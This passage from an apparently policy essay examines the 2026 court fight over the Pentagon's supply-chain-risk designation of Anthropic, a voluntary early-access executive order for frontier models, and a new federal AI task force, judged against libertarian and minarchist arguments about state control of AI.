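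In that order, issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it. She noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the sort of danger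 the law was written for. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Ball, the Cato Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression had joined briefs supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

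By minarchist standards, the department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, as Lin also held. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic punished people for trading with a company that had wronged nobody. Forcing the company to work on the government's terms would have been worse, and Nozick's comparison of taxation with forced labor would fit that threat better than it fits taxes. None of these steps protected the public from an AI catastrophe. The department invoked national defense to try to remove limits that Anthropic had adopted partly for safety.

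### Early access and a new task force

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that invites AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before its release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). It covers models with particularly advanced cybersecurity abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities that spring. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers after classified tests (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

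The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. On paper, it therefore restrains nobody and does not have to meet any of the four conditions. But companies received this invitation three months after the same government had tried to cut one of them off from its customers for saying no, so they may not feel free to decline.

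The order also gives officials a say in who else gets early access, because participating companies can work with the government to choose "trusted partners". A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Officials finished the details of the testing framework in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

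On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, a week after saying that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The task force is supposed to coordinate federal policy, keep the United States ahead in AI and consult consumers, religious groups and companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation, is also a member.

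### Is the state monopolizing AI?

Ball predicted that security agencies would involve themselves in frontier AI whether or not people approved, and by the end of 2026 they had. An intelligence official leads the president's task force, and another decides which models get special treatment. Both work largely out of public view, which supports Ball's advice to set limits on the state's role early.

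The evidence for a monopoly is much weaker. Ball feared that the government would keep the most powerful AI from the public and share it only with people it considered worthy. In 2026 companies kept selling frontier models to everyone, and the order gives the government a month's head start, not exclusive use. In Anthropic's case the government tried to stop using one of the leading models itself, which doesn't fit an attempt to monopolize AI. The chip rule keeps computing power from Chinese companies and leaves American companies in private hands. The unexplained choice of trusted partners comes closest to what Ball feared. If the early access became compulsory and the 30 days became indefinite, officials would decide who may use frontier AI.

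The dispute also bears on Cowen's prediction that giving officials some control will keep them from seizing more. The Pentagon already had Claude on its systems and could use it for almost everything, including offensive hacking, yet it threatened the company over the two remaining limits. Cowen could reply that officials felt the limits gave a private company a veto, which he would expect to provoke them. In that case, giving officials a "feeling of control" may require more concessions from companies than he hopes, because any condition that a company refuses to drop can look like a veto.

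Ball's private certifiers would probably not have prevented the clash either. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and never complained that it was unsafe, so a safety certificate would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic could resist because it was free to refuse a contract and to sue the government afterwards. Those protections are older than any AI policy, and the two courts that ruled on them in 2026 disagreed about how far they go.
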